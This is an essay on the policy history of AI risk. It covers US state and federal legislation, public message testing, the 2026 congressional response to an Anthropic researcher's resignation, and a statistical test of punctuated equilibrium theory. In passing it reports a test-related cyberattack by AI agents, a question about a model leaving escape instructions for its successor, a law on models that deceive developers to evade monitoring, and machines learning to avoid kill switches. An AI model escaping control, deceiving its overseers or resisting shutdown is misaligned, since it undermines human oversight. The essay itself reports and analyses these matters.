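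In 2019, both parties in Illinois agreed that employers should tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. But two years later, a proposal to make some employers also report the race of applicants they hired and rejected drew Republican opposition. In Colorado, a bill on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a straight party-line vote.

Jacobson and colleagues call the manoeuvre in Idaho "subsystem shopping". Unlike venue shoppers, the bill's supporters stayed in the same legislature but attached the issue to a different policy area, where the parties had not yet taken sides. AI made this easy because it touches almost everything and belonged to no established area. Jacobson and colleagues expect the opportunity to shrink as developers lobby more effectively and each party settles on a position.

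All four laws in the study predate ChatGPT and none concerned catastrophe, so the study cannot show what happened to AI risk after 2023. Later bills do fit its pattern, though. SB 1047, which included liability and shutdown requirements, failed, while SB 53 passed with transparency requirements, the same demand that had won agreement in Idaho. The researchers warn that agreement on such light measures may be a "pseudo-consensus", in which one party supports them as a first step and the other as a way to avoid further regulation. Illinois took a further step when it moved from disclosure to audits. The party difference was clearer in Washington, where Biden issued the executive order and Trump revoked it within hours of taking office. But the Senate vote on state laws shows that not all Republicans had settled on deregulation.

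### A weak message for voters

Scientists, executives and politicians drove the events of 2023, while the wider public mostly watched. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which arguments might get the public involved. They showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time from a set of 18 and asked which was most likely and which least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Each person did this 15 times. Forcing people to choose avoids the common survey problem of respondents saying that everything is important.

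The messages covered six themes. Those about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last, behind inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The researchers say in their summary that it performed worst "across all demographics", but it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message could pull down the theme's average, as happened with mental health. Choosing a message in a survey also doesn't show that someone would call a senator.

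Still, the finding deserves some weight because it was unwelcome to the people who produced it, since they accept that AI could cause human extinction and want rules to prevent it. They attribute the result to people's tendency to avoid thinking about death and to engage more readily with dangers that resemble something in their own lives. About 60 percent of people in the polls they cite say they are concerned about losing control of AI, but AI ranks low when people list the problems that matter most to them. Online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement, but searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025, when newspapers reported on a teenager who had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot.

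This helps explain why the reaction of 2025 met so little resistance. Trump could revoke the executive order and lose almost no political support, because few voters had asked for it. But the ban on state laws failed when it threatened what people already cared about, such as their children.

### What was left of 2023

The most visible parts of the 2023 response were gone by mid-2026. No American rule required labs to report their training runs to the federal government, and the summits had turned to other subjects. When an interviewer asked whether lawmakers were treating AI as a massive risk, Parinandi said they were treating it as "a fairly normal policy problem".

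The institutions lasted better than the language of AI safety. Both renamed institutes still tested frontier models for dangerous abilities, though the American one had also taken on the task of supporting the government in its race with China. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that found DeepSeek's models far easier than American ones to use for malicious purposes. The tests were much like those a safety institute would run. Trump's action plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, also called for research on how to understand and control AI systems. Bengio continued to lead the international scientific report on AI safety that governments had commissioned at Bletchley, and its second edition appeared shortly before the Delhi summit.

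The European Union had gone furthest in writing the danger into law. Its AI Act had begun as a law about particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, and legislators added duties for companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models during the negotiations. Boine thinks the resulting law combines incompatible beliefs about what AI is, including one about AI risk. Bengio helped lead the drafting of the code of practice, which explains how companies can comply and lists loss of control among the dangers they must assess.

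California's SB 53 is even more specific. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control. Companies must also report any case, outside a test, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. They have 15 days after discovering it to notify the California Office of Emergency Services. Such deception was a thought experiment in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014.

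## July to December 2026: a second surge of attention in Congress

At the start of 2026, few members of Congress had said much in public about AI risk. For a review early that year, one AI model searched for every member's statements on AI and another scored them. About 20 of the 535 members seemed to take human-level AI seriously, and 151 had said nothing substantial about AI. According to a count that circulated among advocates in mid-2026, 40 members had discussed human-level AI or loss of control.

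These figures do not show that concern doubled in six months, because the first depended on a judgement about how seriously each member took the prospect, while the second included anyone who had raised either subject in public. About a third of the members in the first group worried more that China would get there first than about losing control. Even the larger count covered only 7 percent of Congress.

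### A cyberattack and a resignation

In July, a test that OpenAI was running led to a cyberattack on Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models. The next month, House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. They also wanted the heads of the AI companies to testify under oath. But they were in the minority, and as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could make that happen.

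Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, was freer to act. He wrote to Sam Altman that a Senate subcommittee on disaster management planned to investigate OpenAI's part in the attack, and called the company's conduct "reckless" (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). AI does not obviously fall under disaster management, but committees had claimed jurisdiction over nuclear power in much the same way.

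The surge followed a post on X on 8 September by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just quit Anthropic after four months. He wrote that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and had given up his shares in the company to say so. Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist still at Anthropic, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and another current employee, Samuel Marks, agreed. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action within three days. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI.

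Coxon's claim was hardly new, since Altman and Dario Amodei had signed a warning about extinction in 2023. But a chief executive who calls his product dangerous may also be advertising its power, whereas Coxon lost money by speaking. Four months is a short time to learn what people at a company believe, so his colleagues' agreement probably mattered as much as his own account. Hubinger put the chance that AI destroys humanity within ten years at more than 10 percent and wrote that Anthropic had no plan in place to deal with the problem, according to a press release from Senator Ruben Gallego's office, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*.

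The cyberattack had led to letters and an investigation, but the rush to legislate came in response to the resignation. Members then cited the attack to justify legislating. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to congressional leaders that incidents of "rogue AI agent swarms" breaking into public systems had removed any lingering doubts about the danger. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, quotes the letter and notes that Congress now tends to cooperate across party lines mainly in a crisis.

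### The bills

By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The main proposals on AI risk, most of which predated Coxon's post, differed in how they described the danger and in who would deal with it.

| Sponsors | The danger | The remedy | Who would be in charge |
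|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence that escapes control and causes a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic | Ban superintelligence, and pause advanced AI until there are safety rules | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Lieu and Moran | A powerful system that people cannot stop | A "kill switch" that a person can use | The Department of Homeland Security, which could order shutdowns |
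| Hawley and Blumenthal | Rogue AI agents and loss of control | Federal testing of advanced AI | The Department of Energy |
| Obernolte and Trahan | "Catastrophic risk" from large developers' models | Published safety frameworks, and a three-year block on state laws about AI development | The Department of Commerce |
| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune | "Risks posed by AI systems" | "Commonsense guardrails", with no published text in mid-September | Not yet public |

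Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest, with a bill that would ban any AI system that exceeds human thinking across domains or is capable of destroying humanity. It would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying their own functions. Developers would have to submit plans before building a model and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

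The list of precursors is meant to give regulators earlier signs of danger, because nobody can safely test whether a machine is able to destroy humanity. But the signs may be too common. The libertarian magazine *Reason* argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI systems already in use. Even an ally, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

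The kill switch proposed by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is much easier to explain to a voter. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a similar requirement. One objection to a kill switch, raised after the 2016 research on safe interruption, is that a machine might learn to avoid it. The power to order a shutdown addresses a different problem, that of a company not wanting to use the switch. Moran responded cautiously to Coxon, writing that "we need AI to flourish".

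Hawley and Blumenthal described the danger more as a problem for inspectors to handle. Hawley said the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted to make sure it continued. Their bill would let companies build what they liked until the tests found a problem, so a sceptical colleague would have to accept less to support it than to support a ban.

The choice of department also affects what kind of issue AI risk becomes. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, said that her bill with the California Republican Jay Obernolte would keep AI safety away from the national security agencies and give it to the Commerce Department, so that the work would be "out in the open". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes the bill as the most comprehensive of the bipartisan measures. The bill was unpopular with some safety advocates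 and Democrats because it would block state laws, and the states were the one venue where they had been winning.

The talks between Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune looked the most likely to produce a law, since Thune led the Senate and Cruz chaired its Commerce Committee. People familiar with the talks told Semafor that Coxon's resignation was the main motive and that no other AI safety bill had a realistic chance before the midterm elections. But Thune and Klobuchar had worked on AI legislation together in the previous Congress, so the resignation cannot have been the only motive. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the talks. She wanted independent testing and opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. Within a week of the reports, Thune said he did not know whether the bill would get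 "any traction".

### Johnson, Trump and the sceptics

The House had four working days left before a six-week recess that would last until after the election. Johnson used some of that time for a narrow bill on data centres. He said that companies could regulate themselves, telling reporters, "If they want to slow it down, they should". He also said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China.

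President Trump went further, calling the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them. The question was fair, but he did not consider the obvious answer, that some of them might be frightened. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

Later in September he told the United Nations that whoever won superintelligence would win, and that America was well ahead. Sanders and Casar published their proposal to ban it the next day. The White House had more or less treated superintelligence as science fiction in 2016. Now both sides treated it as a real possibility, though they disagreed about whether it was a prize or a catastrophe.

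Trump's response also fits the usual pattern of negative feedback, in which a protest brings a small concession. He and Johnson invited the heads of the AI companies to the White House, and on 29 September the Associated Press reported that Trump had announced an accord in which leading firms agreed to "self-police". The White House already had a voluntary framework for reviewing the security of frontier models, but it had shared only an outline of it with a few companies. More than two dozen advocates from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the details, and the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to get them.

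The doubters also included the senior Democrat on one House committee, who told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong", referring to Coxon, and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Some Republicans were less dismissive than Trump. Thom Tillis, a retiring senator from North Carolina, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to write the first rules. Congress could then make parts of them law.

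Democrats were also divided. In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) had described a split between those who would compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping rules. Coxon's warning gave both groups a greater sense of urgency but did not settle the argument. Two weeks after the warning, Nix's *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (2026) still found little agreement about what to do.

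### The proposed select committees

Several members proposed to deal with this by creating a select committee on AI. A chamber of Congress creates a select committee for a particular subject, usually for a limited time. Such a committee can typically hold hearings and make recommendations, while the permanent committees keep the right to write bills.

In September, Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked the Senate leaders of both parties for a bipartisan select committee that could subpoena witnesses and documents. It would start with the new Congress in January 2027. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made a similar call (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). In the House, Lieu and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, pressed Hakeem Jeffries, then the minority leader, to set up a select committee if their party won.

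The main resistance came from their own party. Some House Democrats privately objected that the new panel might clash with existing committees over jurisdiction, and LaCasse reports that support would be hard to find among members whose committees already oversee AI. Neither account names the committees, but the bills suggest which have the most to lose. Cruz's Commerce Committee was preparing to consider AI legislation, Hawley was using a Homeland Security subcommittee to investigate OpenAI, and the Hawley and Blumenthal bill would involve whichever committees oversee the Energy Department. In the House, the most likely losers are Energy and Commerce and the science committee. If the permanent committees kept the bills, they would lose mostly hearings, witnesses and press attention. That loss would still matter to chairs, who have traditionally used all three to claim new issues.

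The anonymous Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong still supported a select committee. The member said it "would be a waste" to have staff learn about AI in depth when another panel could do that for them. Limited attention thus led even someone who did not share the alarm behind the new venue to support it. This also suggests a risk for the advocates, because if the committee lets other members stop thinking about AI, it might have few informed allies when it needs votes.

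The proposals also differ in the committee's purpose. Gallego wanted it to examine national security, jobs, children, privacy, civil rights, elections, infrastructure and energy. AI risk could easily become one item among many, as it had at the New Delhi summit. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, proposed a much narrower purpose in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*. Its joint committee of both chambers would deal with the danger from AI systems that do AI research.

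Gallego's joint committee would have far less power than the one that ran nuclear policy after 1946. It would make recommendations and depend on other committees to act on them.

### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers in November. From 3 January 2027 they will choose the committee chairs and hold subpoena power, and Jeffries is to become Speaker. In September he had not decided whether to create a select committee. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reported the party's plans within days of the vote.

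The Democrats' victory made a select committee possible, but may also have made it harder to agree on one. In September, senior Democrats on House committees were not chairs and had few staff, so they were relieved to let someone else handle AI. Now they can expect to become chairs, and each has good reason to want the first hearing with a chief executive under oath.

The Senate leadership contest gave John Hickenlooper, a newly re-elected Democrat from Colorado, another opportunity to push for AI regulation. On 19 November he wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen that the next majority leader should have a "day-one plan" for it (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He also suggested a select committee that would "complement" the work of existing committees, presumably choosing that word to reassure their members. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026),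 published the next day, described Senate Democrats as still debating how best to move quickly.

Hickenlooper's letter shows how the policy image had changed since 2023. He began with young people who cannot find a first job, families worried about energy bills, and farmers short of water because of data centres, before turning to experts' warnings of a catastrophe. This order matches the results of the 2025 message test, in which voters responded far more to jobs and children than to extinction. He also called AI safety one of three priorities on which his party should audition for the 2028 presidential election. He wrote that the committee would help make Democrats the party that Americans trust on AI, an argument better suited to persuading a Democratic leader than to recruiting Republicans.

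His account of the catastrophe was more specific than the 2023 warnings. He asked the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, to keep them from advancing "beyond our ability to control them". Casar also called a ban a priority for the next Congress. I. J. Good had described the process in 1965, and the AAAI panel had doubted in 2009 that it would happen. A ban appealed to legislators in 2026 partly because it was narrower than one on advanced AI as a whole. Hickenlooper still wanted to race China. In an interview, according to *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026), he compared regulating frontier models to regulating nuclear weapons and aeroplanes.

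AI risk also had to compete with another AI story. On 23 November the chipmaker Nvidia reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, while Congress was investigating whether the company had complied with controls on exports to China. Members of both parties demanded answers about Trump's part in the decision. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) includes a running list of the inquiries that lawmakers have promised, and the five newest entries on 24 November all concerned Nvidia. By 4 December the Democrats' plans had broadened again, as the title of the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) suggests. A select committee would give some protection against such competition, since its members could not switch to a subject outside AI, though they could still switch from extinction to chips.

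### California and the courts

While Congress was still debating, California's Governor Newsom had by mid-September signed two more laws on AI safety, neither of which requires a kill switch. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations, by January 2028, to assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 requires a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from selling the audits the law covers.

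The new laws' effects are slow and fairly dull, which may be an advantage. SB 53 relied largely on what companies reported about themselves. The new laws help create a profession of auditors who check the companies. Because these auditors earn their living from safety assessments, they will have a reason to defend the requirement after public attention fades.

On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI company, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Antitrust law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to sell less or charge more, and a joint slowdown can look like such an agreement. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

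The suit showed a problem with Johnson's advice that the companies slow down by themselves if they wanted to. A company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, but coordinating a slowdown with them may lead to a lawsuit. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' answers to a question about this problem. Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but would welcome guidance from regulators.

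On 12 November Public Citizen and other non-profits sued in San Francisco to stop the same four companies and Meta from developing more advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the non-profits relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and cited the companies' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Both groups of plaintiffs built their cases on what AI executives had said in public. Environmental groups in the 1970s had sued under a new statute, but Public Citizen had no comparable law on AI risk, so it had to present the danger as an unfair business practice.

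### The labs under pressure

OpenAI responded to the September alarm within a day. Chris Lehane, its chief of global affairs, wrote on 9 September that the company was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements and wanted global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". OpenAI emailed congressional offices the same day, urging them to act.

This was a smaller reversal than it looked, because OpenAI had already argued when it opposed SB 1047 in 2024 that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government. But it was now willing to ask for binding rules and to accept publicly that they might slow it down. It had a commercial reason to ask, since one federal law could be easier to follow than a different law in each state. With Johnson and Trump opposed, the request also carried little immediate risk for the company.

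On 18 November critics attacked Anthropic's reputation as the careful AI company. The Center for AI Safety, whose 2023 warning about extinction Amodei had signed, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also noted that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause in February. Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark signed, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 names within a week. The Next Web reported that the signatories included both safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI to advance quickly. They probably disagreed about what a safe company would do. But the statement came shortly before Anthropic's planned public share sale, so it reached investors as well as legislators.

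On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new model for research on making AI more capable.

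The delay came twelve days after the statement, but Amodei did not attribute it to the critics, and a company has to plan such a change some time in advance. The delay showed that a lab could still slow down without a rule requiring it to. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, partly because a pause at one company does not stop the others. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic was also continuing.

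### What had become law by early December

Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) described federal bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches as still in committee. The article also cited a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74 percent distrusted the leaders of AI companies. The poll is weak evidence of support for any particular bill, because respondents can favor guardrails without giving anything up or agreeing on which guardrails they want.

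The changes that had taken effect were smaller and came from outside Congress. California had two new statutes whose main deadlines were more than a year away. The White House had an accord and a framework that companies could choose to follow, and Anthropic had a delay in place that it could end. A punctuation in federal policy first requires Congress's attention. The autumn was a success by that measure, but no federal agency had gained a new power over a frontier lab.

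The election will not remove the main obstacles. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold as many as 56 Senate seats. With 56, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most legislation requires, and Hawley might be one of them. But overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so at least eleven Senate Republicans would have to vote against Trump. He can therefore probably block a ban on superintelligence or a mandatory kill switch until he leaves office in January 2029, but he cannot veto a select committee that either chamber creates for itself.

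## How well the history fits the theory

Attention to AI risk rose sharply in 2015, 2023 and the autumn of 2026. These rises look like punctuations, but almost any history has busy and quiet years, so someone looking for bursts will usually find them. Baumgartner and Jones faced the same problem with their case studies, and in the 1990s they and their colleagues began to use a statistical test that depends less on a historian's judgement.

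### The budget test

The test compares the sizes of yearly budget changes. Suppose officials reviewed every programme each year and adjusted its budget to everything that had changed, such as prices, population and the state of the problem. Each adjustment would be the sum of many small influences, some raising the budget and some lowering it, so the changes would roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Most would be small or moderate, and very large ones would be extremely rare.

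According to punctuated equilibrium theory, officials ignore most programmes in most years, so many changes should be tiny. When a programme finally gets their attention, they have years of neglect to make up for and often change it a great deal. Moderate changes should therefore be rarer than in a bell curve, and huge ones much more common. Beyer, Breunig and Radojevic show the two curves side by side in *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory*.

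Baumgartner and colleagues applied the test to 60 categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2003, or up to 3,360 yearly changes. They corrected the figures for inflation and for changes in how the government defined its categories. The graph had a tall, narrow peak of very small changes, too few moderate changes for a bell curve, and a long tail that included increases of more than 160 percent. A bell curve fitted badly even when they drew it without the most extreme 5 percent of changes. Other researchers found the same pattern in American states, Texas school districts and several European countries, including France. France has a centralised government, so the pattern cannot depend entirely on the many competing venues of American politics.

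Kurtosis puts a number on this shape. It is the mean fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance:

kurtosis = mean of (*x* − mean)⁴ ÷ (variance)²

Kurtosis uses the fourth power of each value's distance from the mean, so a value ten times as far away counts 10,000 times as much. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, however wide or narrow it is. A higher figure usually means a sharper peak and fatter tails.

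High kurtosis does not prove that any single programme changed in bursts. Suppose the changes in half the categories followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percent, and those in the other half followed one with a standard deviation of 20 percent. All the changes together would have a kurtosis of 5.9, even though each category's changes were normally distributed. Baumgartner and colleagues found the same shape when they grouped the spending by agency or by broad function, which is reassuring but does not rule out such a mixture. They still need case studies to show that shifts of attention caused the jumps.

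A later version of the theory predicts that hearings, newspaper coverage and the introduction of bills will change more smoothly than laws and budgets, and in American data they do. A committee chair can call a hearing almost alone, but a law has to get through two chambers and past a president. Baumgartner and colleagues call such obstacles friction. Pressure builds up behind them until it is strong enough to force a large change. Beyer and colleagues describe a comparison of 15 American data sets, from stock-market returns to budgets, in which extreme changes were more common the harder it was for people to act together.

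### Why ten years are not enough

If a government's spending on AI safety grew by 2 percent a year for nine years and by 80 percent in the tenth, the mean annual change would be 9.8 percent. Nine of the values would lie 7.8 points below the mean and one would lie 70.2 points above it. The variance would be 547.56 and the mean fourth power of these deviations would be about 2,431,900, so the kurtosis would be 2,431,900 ÷ 547.56², or 8.1.

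A kurtosis of 8.1 is far above 3, but it does not show that the jump was large enough to be a punctuation, because a jump of 20 percent or 800 percent would give the same figure. When nine of ten values are identical and the tenth differs, the tenth is always nine times as far from the mean as each of the others, so the size of the jump cancels out. This is also the highest kurtosis that ten values can have.

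A second jump would make the result more misleading. If spending grew by 80 percent in two of the ten years, the kurtosis would fall to 3.25, close to a bell curve's, even though the history would contain two bursts instead of one. Budget researchers avoid this problem because they have thousands of changes to compare. Someone studying AI risk has one issue and a few short series, so a high or low kurtosis proves little.

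Some of the most interesting series also begin at zero. No American state had a law aimed mainly at catastrophic risks from frontier models until 2025, when California and New York each enacted one. A percentage change from zero is undefined, so the test cannot measure the event that looks most like a punctuation. Other counts are too small for percentage changes to be reliable. The *New York Times* study found 231 mentions of losing control of AI in thirty years, fewer than eight a year, so a handful of extra articles could double a year's count.

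### Papers, money and laws

Even without a formal test, yearly figures can show whether growth was sudden or steady. Keyword searches of arXiv, the website where most AI researchers post their papers, give a rough measure of the amount of research. The table shows the results of two searches, one for papers on AI safety in general, which counted each paper once, and one for papers on training models from human preferences, a technique used to train ChatGPT.

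| Year | AI safety papers | Change | Papers on training from preferences | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 351 | | 25 | |
| 2022 | 427 | 22% | 43 | 72% |
| 2023 | 890 | 108% | 275 | 540% |
| 2024 | 2,191 | 146% | 1,010 | 267% |
| 2025 | 3,813 | 74% | 1,777 | 76% |

In percentage terms, the number of safety papers grew faster after the release of ChatGPT, kept growing very fast for two years and then grew more slowly. This was a surge rather than steady exponential growth or a single jump, though it was gradual by the standards of the budget data. Percentages are a better guide here than an ordinary graph, on which the rise of more than 1,600 papers in 2025 looks like an explosion, because any constant percentage growth eventually looks that way. Kurtosis cannot show whether there was a sudden jump, because with only four yearly changes it cannot exceed 2.3, however large the jump,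 while a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

The searches count words, and word use can change faster than the research does. Once "safety" and "alignment" became respectable labels, researchers had a reason to put them on work they might earlier have called something else. The second search has the opposite problem, because many papers about training from human preferences had little to do with AI risk once that training had become a standard step in making chatbots.

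Funding changed much more abruptly. Open Philanthropy's spending on technical AI safety rose from about $1.2 million in 2015 to $6.6 million in 2016 and $43 million in 2017. The 2017 total included a $30 million grant to OpenAI, without which spending would have doubled that year instead of growing more than sixfold. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly gives away Jaan Tallinn's money, distributed about $18 million in 2022, $42 million in 2023 and $24 million in 2024.

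The swings in AI safety donations do not fit the idea of friction very well. A private donor needs hardly anyone's agreement, so donations should adjust more smoothly than public budgets. They probably swung because there were so few donors that one large gift, or one change of mind, could move the total. A jump in AI safety funding in 2017 may show only that one foundation made an unusual bet, which makes it less informative than a jump in a federal budget, which takes hundreds of people to produce.

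Legislatures provide a third kind of evidence. According to the *AI Index Report 2025* (2025), a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries rose more than ninefold between 2016 and 2024, an average of about 32 percent a year. Growth in 2024 was slower, at 21 percent, from 1,557 mentions to 1,889. These totals fit either steady growth or a quiet period followed by a leap in 2023.

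American state laws on AI look more like a punctuation. Stanford HAI counted one in 2016, 49 in 2023 and 131 in 2024, so the number grew by an average of 74 percent a year up to 2023 and then by 167 percent in a single year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the number for 2025 at 150, an increase of only about 15 percent. The number of laws thus jumped in the year after the surge of public attention and then levelled off, while talk in legislatures grew more evenly. Friction would produce this difference, though the comparison is between American states and the parliaments of 75 countries.

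Neither series measures AI risk. Most of the state laws deal with subjects such as deepfakes, discrimination and mental health chatbots. Stanford HAI also warns that one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones, and SB 53 counts the same in the total as a law on election videos. The figures therefore support only the conclusion that legislators became more active on AI as a whole, in a pattern roughly like the one the theory predicts. For AI risk itself, the evidence for the theory is still the order of events in a single history.

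### Scientific recognition is not policy

Baumgartner and Jones built their theory to explain government decisions, but for most of the history of AI risk, the issue's progress depended on whether philosophers and computer scientists took it seriously. A critic could therefore say that the theory applies to journals and conferences only as a metaphor.

Researchers have already applied the theory far beyond its original subject. Baumgartner and colleagues list studies of Dutch scientific institutions, rivalries between states, and the priority that global health programmes give to different diseases. *Policy Entrepreneurship and Policy Change* (Shockley, 2017) includes the example of a model in which companies stay settled for long periods and then reorganise quickly. That model may fit OpenAI's change from a charity that shared its research to a seller of closed products better than any account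 of congressional committees does.

But the same pattern may have different causes in government and academia. The theory explains bursts of change in government by a shortage of attention at the top. Congress has limited time, so a bill on AI takes time from other bills. Academic recognition is much less scarce. Conference organizers who become interested in AI safety can add a track and accept more papers, and philosophers who cannot get into one journal can start another. Newcomers therefore have less need to displace anyone, and recognition can grow gradually.

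Baumgartner and colleagues accept that applying the theory more widely has made it "somewhat more vague" about what it applies to. They consider this a minor drawback, but it is more serious for AI risk, because the vaguer version can describe almost any change of scientific fashion. The early history does share two features with their cases: people restated the danger to suit a new audience, and the audience's rules affected which version succeeded. The claim that scarce attention produced the bursts is convincing only from 2023, when the issue reached heads of government and legislatures.

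### Venues that nobody had to leave

Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, but AI risk's move to new venues did not eliminate the old ones. Philosophers went on publishing after computer scientists took up the subject, and the conferences grew after companies hired many of their best researchers. The Oxford institute closed because of a quarrel with its university, not because a company had taken over its work.

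The theory allows an old venue to lose influence without disappearing. Baumgartner and colleagues write that agencies which used to dominate an issue may be "forced to share their power" with newcomers. The relevant measure is then each group's share of influence, and congressional hearings on AI provide some figures. According to Stanford HAI, 102 witnesses appeared at these hearings in 2025, compared with only 5 in 2017. Companies became the largest group, as their share of the witnesses grew from 13 to 37 percent, while the share of academics fell to 15 percent. But the number of academics still grew, since 15 percent of 102 is about 15 people, three times the total number of witnesses in 2017.

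Authority shifted, but without the defeat that ends a policy monopoly in the standard account. In the nuclear case, the image of danger largely displaced the image of progress. Because AI had no such defeat, older images of its risks stayed in use as new ones were added. In 2026 a philosopher could still write about the loss of humanity's future, while a conference reviewer asked about reward hacking, a lab tested whether its models could help with biological weapons and a senator talked about rogue agents. Each could use the term "AI safety" for a different concern.

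Having several venues helps people who want action, because a setback in one leaves the others working. When federal interest faded in 2025, the labs' frameworks and the state legislatures remained. The spread of venues may also explain why no new equilibrium has formed, since no single group has the authority to settle which danger comes first.

### The same people in every venue

The moves from philosophy to conferences, and from conferences to companies, were not independent, because some of the same people and organisations were involved in them. Jaan Tallinn helped to found or finance Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Future of Life Institute and Anthropic. Dario Amodei reviewed safety grants and co-wrote a research agenda before he co-founded Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute organised the polite open letter of 2015 and the blunter one of 2023.

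This weakens the evidence considerably. Four unrelated groups each taking up AI risk after someone described it in a new way would be four observations in favour of the theory, but if the same few dozen people carried it from place to place with the same donors' money, it is closer to one observation of a determined campaign. A single shock could also affect every venue at once. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the owners of a cryptocurrency exchange, gave at least $18 million within a few months to work on AI safety. The exchange collapsed that November and the money stopped, for reasons unrelated to how anyone saw AI.

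A defender of the theory can reply that someone always has to promote an issue. Political scientists call people who invest time, money or reputation in getting a proposal adopted "policy entrepreneurs". Baumgartner and Jones describe them as trying to change how others understand an issue. But Shockley argues that this role is incidental in their theory, since their model would work the same way whoever the entrepreneurs were and gives them little power to cause anything.

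He proposes to repair this with two ideas from economics. Joseph Schumpeter's entrepreneur upsets a settled market by introducing something new, while Israel Kirzner's notices an opportunity that others have missed and, by taking it, moves the market back towards balance. OpenAI's founders were closer to Schumpeter's type, since they created a new kind of organisation. The organisers of the 2015 letter were closer to Kirzner's, because they noticed that deep learning had made researchers more willing to listen and offered them wording they could sign. The distinction helps describe what people did, but it still does not show that events would have gone differently without them.

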